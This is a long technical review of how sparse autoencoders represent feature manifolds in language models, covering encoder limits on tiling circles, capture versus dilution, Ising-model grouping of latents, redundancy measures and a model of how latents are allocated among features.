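The theorem about L1 and the experiments with varying strength appear to contradict each other. Dalili and Mahdavi assume a fixed strength, but the same argument works at every strength above λ√d. A new direction that lowers the loss at each of these strengths also lowers the average loss. With Michaud and colleagues' penalty, all strengths between 0.5 and 2 exceed λ√d in any subspace with fewer than 100 dimensions. Extra directions should therefore have kept reducing the loss, but the trained SAEs gained almost nothing from them.

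The theorem assumes that the SAE has the best activations for each input, but a trained SAE has to compute them all with one fixed encoder. The loss in the theorem is therefore a lower bound on the loss of an SAE with the same decoder, and lowering that bound doesn't mean that the encoder can get any closer to it.

Sparse coding, an older method than the SAE, searches for the best activations for each input. An SAE replaces this search with a single calculation, which is much faster but less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, note the same trade-off in SAEs for vision models. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap is unavoidable in general. They show that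 if a model stores more features than it has dimensions and at least two can be active together in any combination, no encoder with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity can always recover the right activations.

The triangle of features A, B and C from the first section shows why. If an activation (x, y) contains A and B but not C, the strength of A is x + 0.58y. If it contains A and C but not B, the strength is x − 0.58y. A ReLU latent calculates only one weighted sum of x and y, so it can't match A's strength in both cases.

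### What a ReLU encoder can do on a circle

The same limitation affects tiling. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent always fires on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In two dimensions, that boundary is a straight line. The line cuts off an arc of a circle of fixed radius, so a latent can easily specialize in one part of the circle. When the strength varies, the radius varies too, and the same line cuts off arcs of different lengths.

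Suppose an SAE has eight latents spaced evenly around a circle, and each should fire only within 45 degrees of its own direction. At strength 1, a threshold of 0.71 on the dot product achieves this. At strength 0.5, no latent reaches the threshold, so the SAE can't reconstruct anything. At strength 2, each latent fires within 69 degrees, and about three are active at once. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 lets each latent fire within 45 degrees at strength 0.5, but at strength 2 it then fires within 80 degrees on either side, which is almost half the circle.

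Only a threshold of zero works equally well at every strength, and each latent then fires on half the circle. If the points are spread evenly over all angles, the encoder has no biases, and it reconstructs every point exactly, then adding latents no longer reduces the L1 penalty.

1. Compare the reconstruction of a point x with that of the opposite point, −x. A latent that fires on one doesn't fire on the other.
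2. Subtracting the second reconstruction from the first must give 2x. For this to hold at every point on a circle, the lengths of the detecting vectors must add up to at least 4.
3. A latent whose detecting vector has length ℓ has an average activation of ℓ/π at strength 1. The average sum of all activations is therefore at least 4/π, or 1.27.

The four latents along the axes already achieve this minimum, so a ReLU SAE of this kind gains nothing from adding more. The same argument gives two latents per dimension in higher dimensions. It doesn't rule out a small gain from using thresholds and accepting some error, but it explains why the loss levels off where it does.

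Hindupur and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment on separate concepts. They generated six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. They used F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well single latents picked out each cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a distant cluster but at most 0.5 on a near one. Each near cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three distant ones, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one distant cluster. A latent for a weak concept in one direction will therefore also fire on strong concepts in neighboring directions.

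If the weakness of the encoder prevents tiling, an SAE with a better encoder should tile manifolds more, even when their strength varies. O'Neill and colleagues found that more powerful encoders recovered the true activations of synthetic data more accurately and gave more interpretable features on GPT-2, but these benefits may come with more latents per manifold.

### TopK SAEs and off-center circles

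TopK latents don't have this problem with strength. Whether a latent fires depends on how its dot product with the activation compares with those of the other latents. If the SAE has no biases, doubling the activation doubles every dot product and leaves their order unchanged. Hindupur and colleagues describe the resulting regions as pyramids with their tips at the origin, which get wider with distance as the feature does.

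When k = 1 and the detecting vectors equal the decoder directions, a TopK encoder finds the best activation for every point on the circle by selecting the nearest direction and activating it at the right strength. The error calculation for one active latent therefore applies at every strength, and we shouldn't expect such an SAE to stop at two latents per dimension.

With a larger k, a TopK SAE can either use a few latents as axes or tile the data with many latents. Hindupur and colleagues tested values of k from 4 to 64 on data with six clusters. At high values, the SAE reconstructed all the data with two of its 128 latents, which served as perpendicular axes. Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAE, with k = 4, tiled a circle instead. Both SAEs could activate more latents than the data had dimensions, so reconstruction error alone gave little reason to prefer either solution. The outcome may depend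 on the noise, the starting weights and how the training treats unused latents.

Even for ReLU SAEs, this result may not apply to the manifolds in language models, because Michaud and colleagues centered all their shapes on the origin. The circles that Engels and colleagues found are closer to cones, so a ReLU latent can select an arc without a threshold that depends on strength.

For example, suppose the points have the form

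s × (1, cos θ, sin θ)

where s is the strength and θ is the position on the circle. A latent with the detecting vector (−0.71, 1, 0) and no bias calculates s × (cos θ − 0.71). This is positive whenever θ is within 45 degrees of zero, whatever the strength. The first coordinate grows with s and so provides a threshold that adjusts itself.

Tiling can also greatly reduce the sum of activations here. At s = 1, each point has a length of 1.41, which is roughly the sum that an SAE with many latents around the cone would need. An SAE with one latent for the center of the circle and four for the axes would need 2.27 on average. For the weekday circle in Mistral, using many latents could therefore be both possible for an SAE and favored by its training, even though the strength of the feature varies.

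## How do trained dictionaries represent known manifolds, and can the pieces be regrouped?

To see how SAEs represent manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues used manifolds whose shapes they already knew. These were artificial shapes embedded in synthetic activations, and concepts such as temperature and color in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the SAEs spread each manifold over many more latents than it has dimensions. The researchers then looked for a way to identify which latents represent the same manifold without knowing the manifold in advance.

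### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues define an SAE as capturing a manifold at precision ε if one group of latents, with no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, reconstructs every point on the manifold to within ε when all other latents are ignored.

They divide tiling into two kinds. In shattering, the latents split the manifold into regions that barely overlap, so only one or a few latents fire at each point. In dilution, the regions overlap heavily and several partly redundant latents cover each point. The total number of latents is then much larger than the subspace dimension, often by a factor of ten.

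An SAE that has captured the circle of weekdays might use the same two latents for every day. An SAE that has shattered the circle might use seven latents, one for each day. An SAE that has diluted it might use 20, of which five fire on Tuesday and three of those five also fire on Wednesday. All three can reconstruct the circle well, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary captures a manifold with k subspace dimensions under three conditions:

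- Some k decoder directions exactly span the manifold's subspace.
- No two decoder directions in the dictionary are too similar. Their cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, must stay below 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs the manifold's points with a small error. The precision of the capture is proportional to this error.

For a circle, the limit on similarity is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70 degrees apart. Only two such directions fit in a plane, so the conditions rule out tiling from the start. They also rule out the four-latent solution from the previous section, because its opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1.

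The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a slower algorithm that picks latents one at a time and allows negative strengths. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable dictionary can capture a manifold, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

### Forty-eight known shapes

For the synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues made six versions of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled all 48 to the same average size and placed each in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million activations, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

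Since they knew what each shape contributed to an activation, they could measure capture directly:

1. Choose the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variation in the shape's contribution.
2. Subtract what that direction explains, choose the best latent for the remainder, and continue until there are n latents.
3. Set all other latents to zero and compare the reconstruction with the shape's true contribution.

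If the SAE has captured the shape, it should already reconstruct it well when n equals the dimension of the shape's subspace. Capture was best near k = 4 and got worse at lower and higher k, although k = 3 was the only lower value tested. High k led to dilution, meaning that many redundant latents fired at each point.

Even at its best, the SAE can't have captured every shape. The shapes average about 2.6 dimensions, so representing four of them with basis directions takes about ten active latents, but k = 4 allows only one per shape on average. In a similar test in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a TopK SAE recovered only about 53% of each shape's variation, compared with 93–97% for dictionaries made of small subspaces.

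To track the change between regimes, Bhalla and colleagues also counted the latents that fired on at least 10% of a shape's points. This count can miss fine shattering. If 24 latents divided a circle equally, each would fire on about 4% of it, and the count would be zero.

Allowing many latents to be active doesn't always cause dilution. Dalili and Mahdavi's SAEs had 64 active latents but used only about two per dimension. The two studies used different data and counted latents differently, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

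### Years, days and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues next trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. The main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

They tested these SAEs on nine concepts, mostly using template sentences. For example, 150 sentences gave a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and 420 gave a time on a day of the week. Averaged over concepts and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving as they added latents and leveled off only well beyond each manifold's subspace dimension. They concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

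This is good evidence against compact capture, but it may overstate how many latents each manifold uses. Nobody knows exactly what a manifold contributes to a real activation, so the test has to use the variation between the template sentences. Changing 40 degrees to 90 also changes the number, which the model may represent separately from the temperature. Some of the additional latents could represent features like this instead of the manifold.

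The latents for years, for example, are hard to untangle. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to a year's final digit, firing once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Together, ten digit latents and 20 decade latents could identify any of 200 years. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to how groups of neurons in the brain encode a quantity, with each neuron responding to part of its range.

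The digit latents have a simpler explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "1987" into "198" and "7", and the researchers took the activation at the last token, so a latent for the token "7" would show the same pattern. The two explanations are compatible if the years form a helix that turns once per decade, because years with the same final digit would then line up along one side. But the digit latents alone are not enough to establish that the model has a single feature for years rather than separate features for the digit and the decade.

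For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space that best fits the activations and recorded which latent was most active at each point. Different days had different most active latents. The TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and the L1 SAEs divided it with flat boundaries, as we would expect from the kinds of region each encoder can select.

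### Why related latents are hard to recognize

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives an example from the temperature manifold. A latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and one labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. A sentence about one temperature is unlikely to activate both, and their decoder directions may have little in common. It would therefore be hard to tell from these two latents alone that they belong to one manifold.

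The most obvious way to group latents is to compare their decoder directions. Engels and colleagues argued that this should work because sparsity encourages an SAE to cover a circle with many latents, and neighboring latents will have similar directions. A chain of neighbors then connects latents on opposite sides of the circle, which places them in the same group.

For latents spaced evenly around a circle, the similarity between neighbors depends on how many there are.

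| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbors | Cosine similarity of neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 |
| 7 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the method finds the groups of 7 and 12 but misses the group of 4. It therefore works best when the SAE tiles a manifold finely and fails when the SAE captures it with perpendicular directions.

On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method correctly sorted the latents of a 64-latent SAE. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbors, dropped links below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups of two to 1,000 latents. Of the roughly 2,000 groups they inspected by hand, only the day and month circles stood out.

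If the threshold is too low, all the latents merge into one group, and if it is too high, they all separate. The weekday group appeared over a fairly wide range in between.

Related latents don't always have similar directions. Peng and colleagues compared 22 latents for one- and two-letter prefixes starting with "a", such as "ac". The median cosine similarity between pairs was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.01 in one with 131,072. These prefixes don't form a known manifold, and some of the latents were poor detectors of their prefixes, but the comparison shows that related latents can have almost no similarity in a wider SAE.

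Decoder similarity can also find latents that are related in the wrong way. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a search that started from a wedding latent in an SAE for the first Gemma 2B model. Searching for similar decoder directions found latents for parents and siblings, while searching for similar effects on the model's output found latents for wedding invitations, ceremonies, and brides and grooms. Both methods found "marriage" and "wife". The researchers chose the group members by judgment, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

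Zhang and Wang defend decoder similarity for a different purpose, which is testing whether two latents are redundant. It makes sense to compare what the latents add to the reconstruction for that purpose, but two latents on the same manifold need not be redundant. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that the measure doesn't test whether latents are active on the same tokens.

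### Grouping latents that fire together

An alternative is to group latents by when they fire. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, this produced a group for expressions of quantity. The latents for "some of" and "all of" both fired on "many of", and their relative strengths shifted as the wording changed from "many of" toward "almost all of". The group looks like a scale of quantity on which the latents cover overlapping parts.

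Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller groups in wider SAEs, which they took as a reassuring sign that latents become more independent as the dictionary grows. But finer tiling would also produce fewer and smaller groups. If a wider SAE splits the scale of quantity into regions that don't overlap, the latents for those regions will stop firing together even though they still belong to one feature. Their Jaccard similarity will then be zero, the same as for two unrelated latents that happen never to fire together.

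Simple counts of joint firing have other problems. Latents for temperature and wind speed may fire together because both are common in weather reports, and a latent that fires almost everywhere will fire with every other latent.

At a very coarse scale, latents that fire together tend to have similar decoder directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped 16,000 Gemma latents by whether they fired within the same 256-token stretch of text. One large group was active on code and mathematics, and its decoder directions were also close together. Of the five measures of joint firing they compared, the phi coefficient, a correlation for on/off variables, matched the directions best. But a group that contains all of mathematics is far too broad to identify a manifold.

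### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a measure that would count mutual exclusion as a relationship and discount indirect links. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum includes each pair of latents once. The field hᵢ describes how readily latent i fires whatever the others do. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how two latents affect each other's chances of firing once the model has accounted for all the rest.

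If every other latent stays the same, switching latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling Jᵢⱼ of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about 7.4, and a coupling of zero leaves them unchanged.

A latent that fires almost everywhere gets a large field and doesn't need strong couplings. If a third latent detects weather reports, it can account for temperature and wind speed occurring together, so the coupling between those two can be close to zero. This correction works only if the dictionary contains latents that track the shared topic; otherwise, the coupling still includes the indirect link.

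*Inverse spin glass and related maximum entropy problems* (2013) gives a general reason to choose this model. Of all models that match the observed pairwise correlations of a set of on/off variables, it has the least additional structure. Neuroscientists use it for the same reason. *Ensemble Inhibition and Excitation in the Human Cortex* (2018) notes that neuroscientists' versions allow a coupling between any two units, whereas couplings in physics usually follow a regular lattice.

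The full procedure has four steps:

1. Record which latents fire on many activations, ignoring how strongly they fire.
2. Fit the fields and couplings by predicting whether each latent fires from the states of all the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings.
3. Ignore the signs of the couplings and divide the latents into groups with strong couplings inside them.
4. Check whether each group's activity varies mainly in a few dimensions, as it should if the group represents a manifold.

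The signs become useful again once there is a group, because they suggest how the SAE represents the manifold.

| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the subspace dimension | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Much larger | A mixture |

These signatures don't quite fit the four-latent solution for a circle. Latents on different axes often fire together, but latents for opposite directions never do, so four of the six pairs would have positive couplings and two would have negative ones. Judged by sign alone, the solution could be mistaken for dilution, although it is as compact as nonnegative activations allow.

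On the synthetic shapes, the couplings formed clean groups that matched the true manifolds when k was between about 8 and 16. Reconstructing the activations from one group at a time reproduced the shapes. At lower k, the SAEs shared latents between manifolds, and at higher k, single manifolds broke into several groups. Grouping therefore worked best at a higher k than capture, which peaked at k = 4. Four shapes need about ten active latents for a basis, which may be why grouping worked in this range.

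### Which measure recovered the known groups?

On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents. They took the three latents that best represented each of three manifolds (colors, days and temperature) and calculated the similarity of every pair among the nine with each measure. They looked for high values within each manifold and low values between manifolds.

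| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | Directions | Did not recover the groups |
| Pearson correlation | Strengths of activation | Did not recover the groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint firing relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one latent fires when the other does | Among the two clearest |
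| Ising coupling | Direct dependence between the latents | Among the two clearest |

The comparison is very small. Only nine of the 36 pairs join latents from the same manifold, and the researchers judged the results from plots of the similarities. The comparison also doesn't justify the Ising model's added complexity, because conditional co-activation is much simpler and did about as well. Co-activation can't detect latents that exclude each other, so its success suggests that these latents overlap. The Ising model should have a clearer advantage on shattered manifolds, which this test may not have included.

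The test probably also disadvantaged decoder similarity. If the researchers chose the three latents with the same step-by-step procedure as before, each choice favored directions that explained something the previous ones didn't, which tends to exclude latents with similar directions. Using three latents per manifold also removes the neighbors that Engels and colleagues relied on to form chains. On an evenly spaced weekday circle, the latents for Monday and Wednesday have a cosine similarity of −0.22, and only Tuesday's latent would connect them.

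Engels and colleagues had suggested combining the two kinds of evidence, for example by linking latents if either their cosine similarity or their Jaccard similarity is high. A fair comparison would test all these methods on the same SAEs, using complete groups of latents for many known manifolds.

Groups based on decoder similarity show some redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi compared the number of latents in such groups with the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variation in their directions. The median ratio was 2.18 in a GPT-2 SAE and 1.67 in a Mistral SAE. Even perpendicular directions would have a ratio of about 1.25, because four-fifths of the dimensions would explain 80% of the variation. The redundancy in these groups is much less than the factor of ten that Bhalla and colleagues describe, perhaps because grouping by direction misses many related latents.

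### A possible manifold for uncertainty

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the Ising procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't known about, which seems to represent uncertainty in scientific writing, from precise measurements to large errors.

This is a useful hypothesis about the model, but it still needs to be tested by moving an activation along the manifold and checking whether the output changes as expected, as it did for temperature and color.

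Recovering known manifolds is also easier than showing that most of the proposed groups are real. The three recovered examples show that the method can work, but not how many manifolds it missed or how many of the groups were false positives.

Mutual exclusion is especially hard to detect between rare latents. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they would fire together by chance once in 100 million tokens. A sample of ten million tokens would probably contain no overlap whether or not the latents excluded each other, so the couplings between the narrowest latents may be the least reliable. An SAE of this size also has more than 500 million possible couplings.

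Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as possible but unreliable. A latent that responds to several things blurs the pattern of joint firing, and in the dilution regime the couplings don't divide cleanly into groups, so the procedure needs its final check. They found dilution in Llama, which means the method works least well in the case that most needs it. They call regrouping a workaround until there are dictionaries that treat manifolds as units, and Goodfire likewise doubts that regrouping an SAE's latents after training is the most efficient approach.

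## How many latents go to near-duplicates, and do they crowd out rare concepts?

Because a dictionary has a fixed width, latents that copy one another could leave rare concepts without latents of their own. Using too many latents for one manifold, such as twenty on a circle that needs only four, could have the same effect. To know how serious this is, researchers have to count the excess latents, which means telling copies from latents that are merely related.

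### Telling a copy from a neighbor

An exact copy of a latent would have the same decoder direction, fire on the same tokens and change the model's output in the same way. Most studies check only one of these three properties.

Decoder similarity takes the least compute to check because it needs only the SAE's weights. Leask and colleagues compared latents from two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Above a cosine similarity of 0.5, decoder similarity was a good guide to how similarly the latents fired, with an R² of 0.87. It may be a worse guide within a single SAE, because training encourages separate SAEs to learn the same common concepts but gives two latents in the same SAE less incentive to share both a direction and a firing pattern.

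Latents can also have similar directions because they mix some of the same features. Suppose one latent combines "the" with physics and another combines "the" with topology, with "the" weighted twice as heavily as the subject in both. If the three features are perpendicular, the latents have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although neither is a copy of the other. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows a related effect in toy data. When an SAE has too many or too few active latents, its latents mix correlated features, and their decoder directions become more similar on average. The average similarity was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true L0.

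Overlap in firing has the opposite weakness, because it ignores what the latents add to the reconstruction. Two latents that serve as the axes of a circle can fire on many of the same tokens while adding perpendicular vectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports Jaccard similarities between sibling latents, which share a parent in a concept hierarchy, for SAEs trained on two vision models. About 1,700 latents for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Most of these were low in the hierarchy, where concepts are narrow, and it was hard to tell automatically which were redundant and which were just very similar.

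Comparing latents' effects on the model's output seems the most relevant test for near-duplicates, but it takes a lot of compute and can mislead. For example, SAEs for two separately trained one-layer models each had a latent for "pone", an abbreviation of a journal's name in citations. The latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the score of the period that comes next. Their effects differed on thousands of other tokens, but those tokens were too unlikely for the difference to matter.

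One latent can also have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on three SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. For many texts on which a given latent was active, they reconstructed an activation with and without that latent, ran the rest of the model on both versions and subtracted the resulting token scores.

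Few latents changed the scores in one consistent direction. Latents involved in copying a word from the prompt had especially scattered effects, as expected, since the word to copy differs between prompts. The effects of latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often stayed within a few directions. Because effects vary with the text, researchers need to test two latents on the same text to compare them fairly. This is a problem if the latents never fire together, because removing a latent that isn't active changes nothing.

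### Same direction, different inputs

Zhang and Wang avoided this problem by adding decoder directions to activations instead of removing them. They studied two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their detecting vectors had one of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together on only seven tokens.

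The researchers took 18 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", on which neither latent was active at the last word. They added a vector of the same length along each decoder direction in turn. Both vectors raised the score of "aim" as the next word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the two effects varied similarly across prompts.

Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding, meaning that the SAE splits one direction among latents that fire in different contexts. Someone who traces the model's answer to one of these latents would then mistake the context for part of the concept. However, Zhang and Wang chose the word "aim" after exploring the latents' effects, and measured the effect on that word alone. We would also expect two vectors with a similarity of 0.74 to have fairly similar effects. The experiment shows that the latents have overlapping effects, but not that the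 model has a single feature for both.

To see how common such cases are, they sorted pairs of latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 by how much their firing overlapped. They included only latents that fired at least 20 times, and compared the similar pairs with pairs from the same SAEs that had a similarity below 0.3.

| Pattern of firing | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions |
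|---|---|---|
| Each fires on at least 80% of the other's tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One fires mostly within the other's tokens, but not vice versa | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Almost no overlap | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Fewer than a third of the pairs with similar directions look like copies. Pairs in the second row could be a broad latent and a narrower one, and pairs in the third row could be shards, subtypes or neighboring pieces of a manifold.

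The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol example texts for the pairs with almost no overlap. In two separate passes, it identified 15.8% of those with similar directions as distinct subtypes of a common category, compared with 3.3% of the control pairs. For about half of the pairs, it didn't have enough evidence to judge both latents. One pair, with a decoder similarity of 0.76, had one latent for "they" and another for "he" and "she". Treating these two latents as copies would lose a distinction that a model needs to choose between "are" and "is".

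### How many latents have a very close neighbor?

If an SAE covers a manifold with many latents, neighboring latents should have almost the same decoder direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they found the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. These similarities were much higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high.

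Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, none of those neighbors activated on any of more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs can't be tiling a manifold.

Many of the live latents in the group fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues can't explain this, but they wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training. When two latents became too similar, training may have turned one off to reduce L0.

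Few latents have very close neighbors, which is evidence against very fine tiling of simple shapes. Latents spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity above 0.97 to their neighbors only if there are at least 26 of them, so a circle divided among 12 latents would contain no pairs that close. Shapes with more dimensions are even easier to miss. If 10,000 latents pointed in random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace, only about 7% would have a neighbor that close. An SAE could therefore use thousands of latents for one such feature without producing many similarities above 0.97.

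Michaud and colleagues found many more close neighbors in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, with 7,680 latents and an L1 penalty, than in the Gemma Scope SAEs. They point out that these neighbors could be copies, because L1 does little to discourage them. Replacing a latent that fires at strength 1 with two exact copies that each fire at 0.5 changes neither the reconstruction nor the L1 penalty. An L0 penalty, like the one used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs, would double, so it discourages copies. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, since the two sets of SAEs also differ in width and in the type of model.

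Some SAE designs may make duplicates hard to avoid. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE that divides its latents among several "experts" and uses only one expert per input. If a concept appears in inputs that go to different experts, each expert may need its own latent for it. The paper estimates the number of duplicates from the share of latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbor exceeds a chosen threshold. This measure is convenient for comparing designs, but it has all the weaknesses of decoder similarity.

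### Redundancy among the dominant latents

An average over all latents can hide redundancy in the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang therefore measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total latent activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In each of more than 600 SAEs, they ranked the latents by dominance and divided them into quarters. They counted two latents as redundant if their decoder similarity was at least 0.7.

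They then divided each quarter's share of the latents in redundant pairs by its share of all active latents, counting a latent once for each redundant pair it belonged to. A ratio of 1 means that redundancy was as common in that quarter as overall. For the most dominant quarter, the median ratio was 1.64 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74), and the ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs.

Usually, few latents were redundant. Depending on the SAE design, 0.2% to 3.8% of latents in the most dominant quarter had a redundant partner. These figures are probably too low because they appear to include only partners in the same quarter. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant latents had a partner in that quarter, but 93% had one somewhere in the dictionary.

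The result also depends on which latents count as active. The researchers excluded pairs in which either latent failed to fire in a sample of about 12,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would usually fail this test, although it isn't dead. In an earlier version of the analysis, which compared only latents in the same quarter, including these pairs changed the results for two designs. Standard ReLU SAEs then had about as many redundant pairs in the least dominant quarter as in the most dominant one, and JumpReLU SAEs had more in the least dominant quarter.

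Zhang and Wang attribute many of the excluded pairs to dead latents that have stayed close to their random starting directions. This is puzzling because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so two of them would practically never reach a similarity of 0.7 by chance. Something in the starting procedure or in training must have brought them together.

They also found that dominant latents were slightly harder to interpret. A language model wrote a short description of each latent from its strongest examples. A language model judge then used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly they would activate the latent. The judge got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Random guessing would get it right about 17% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers compared latents that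 fire about equally often.

This difference is small and may not extend to larger models. In SAEs for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the dominant latents scored worse in only 42–50% of cases, compared with 75% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers didn't repeat the redundancy measurement on these models.

Even so, redundancy among dominant latents is roughly what we would expect if SAEs benefit most from giving extra latents to common features.

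### Where do additional latents reduce the loss most?

Michaud and colleagues turned this idea into a model of how an SAE divides its latents among features. They adapted it from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which describes how neural networks divide their capacity among parts of their data. The model assumes that

- each latent fires for only one feature,
- its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and
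- the subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

The total loss is then the sum of the losses on the separate features:

total loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is how many latents it has, and L(n) is the loss on a feature with n latents. The nᵢ must add up to the dictionary width N. Absorption and combinations of features violate these assumptions, which Michaud and colleagues accept for the sake of simplicity.

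If every feature has a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and a second would not reduce the loss further. The best use of N latents is then to represent the N most common features. Each additional latent adds a rarer feature, so duplicates don't crowd out rare features.

Now suppose the features are manifolds and the loss on each keeps falling as it gets more latents. In the model, the frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α makes rare features rarer relative to common ones. The loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β), so a smaller β makes the loss fall more slowly.

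The best allocation follows in a few steps:

1. Giving feature i one more latent saves about pᵢ × βnᵢ^(−(1+β)).
2. At the best allocation, this saving is the same for every feature. If it weren't, moving a latent to a feature with a larger saving would lower the loss.
3. So nᵢ must be proportional to i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).
4. Let D be the number of features that get any latents. The rarest of them gets about one, so nᵢ = (D/i)^γ.
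5. Adding these up gives N = D^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ)).

If α is smaller than β, then γ is less than 1, and the sum in brackets grows in proportion to D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so an SAE ten times as wide finds ten times as many features. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the SAE finds about one feature for every four latents, regardless of its width.

If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1, and the sum approaches a fixed number. D is then proportional to N^(1/γ), so the number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. The most common feature alone takes about a third of the latents in a very wide SAE.

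In this model, the latents that crowd out rare concepts each slightly improve the reconstruction or sparsity of a common feature. They aren't exact copies, because a copy wouldn't lower the loss. Removing near-duplicates would therefore not solve the problem, and better training could make it worse by bringing the SAE closer to the allocation of latents that minimizes the loss.

### 100 million latents for 3 million features

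A single manifold can cause severe crowding. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents and α = 0.5. Only the most common feature was a manifold, and every other feature needed just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, the SAE found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

We can check this result by comparing savings, with frequencies measured relative to the most common feature. If β = 0.05, one more latent on a manifold that already has 97 million saves 0.05 × 97,000,000^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10^(−10). A latent for the feature with rank i saves i^(−1.5), which falls to the same value at a rank of about 3 million. A latent for any rarer feature therefore saves less than another latent on the manifold.

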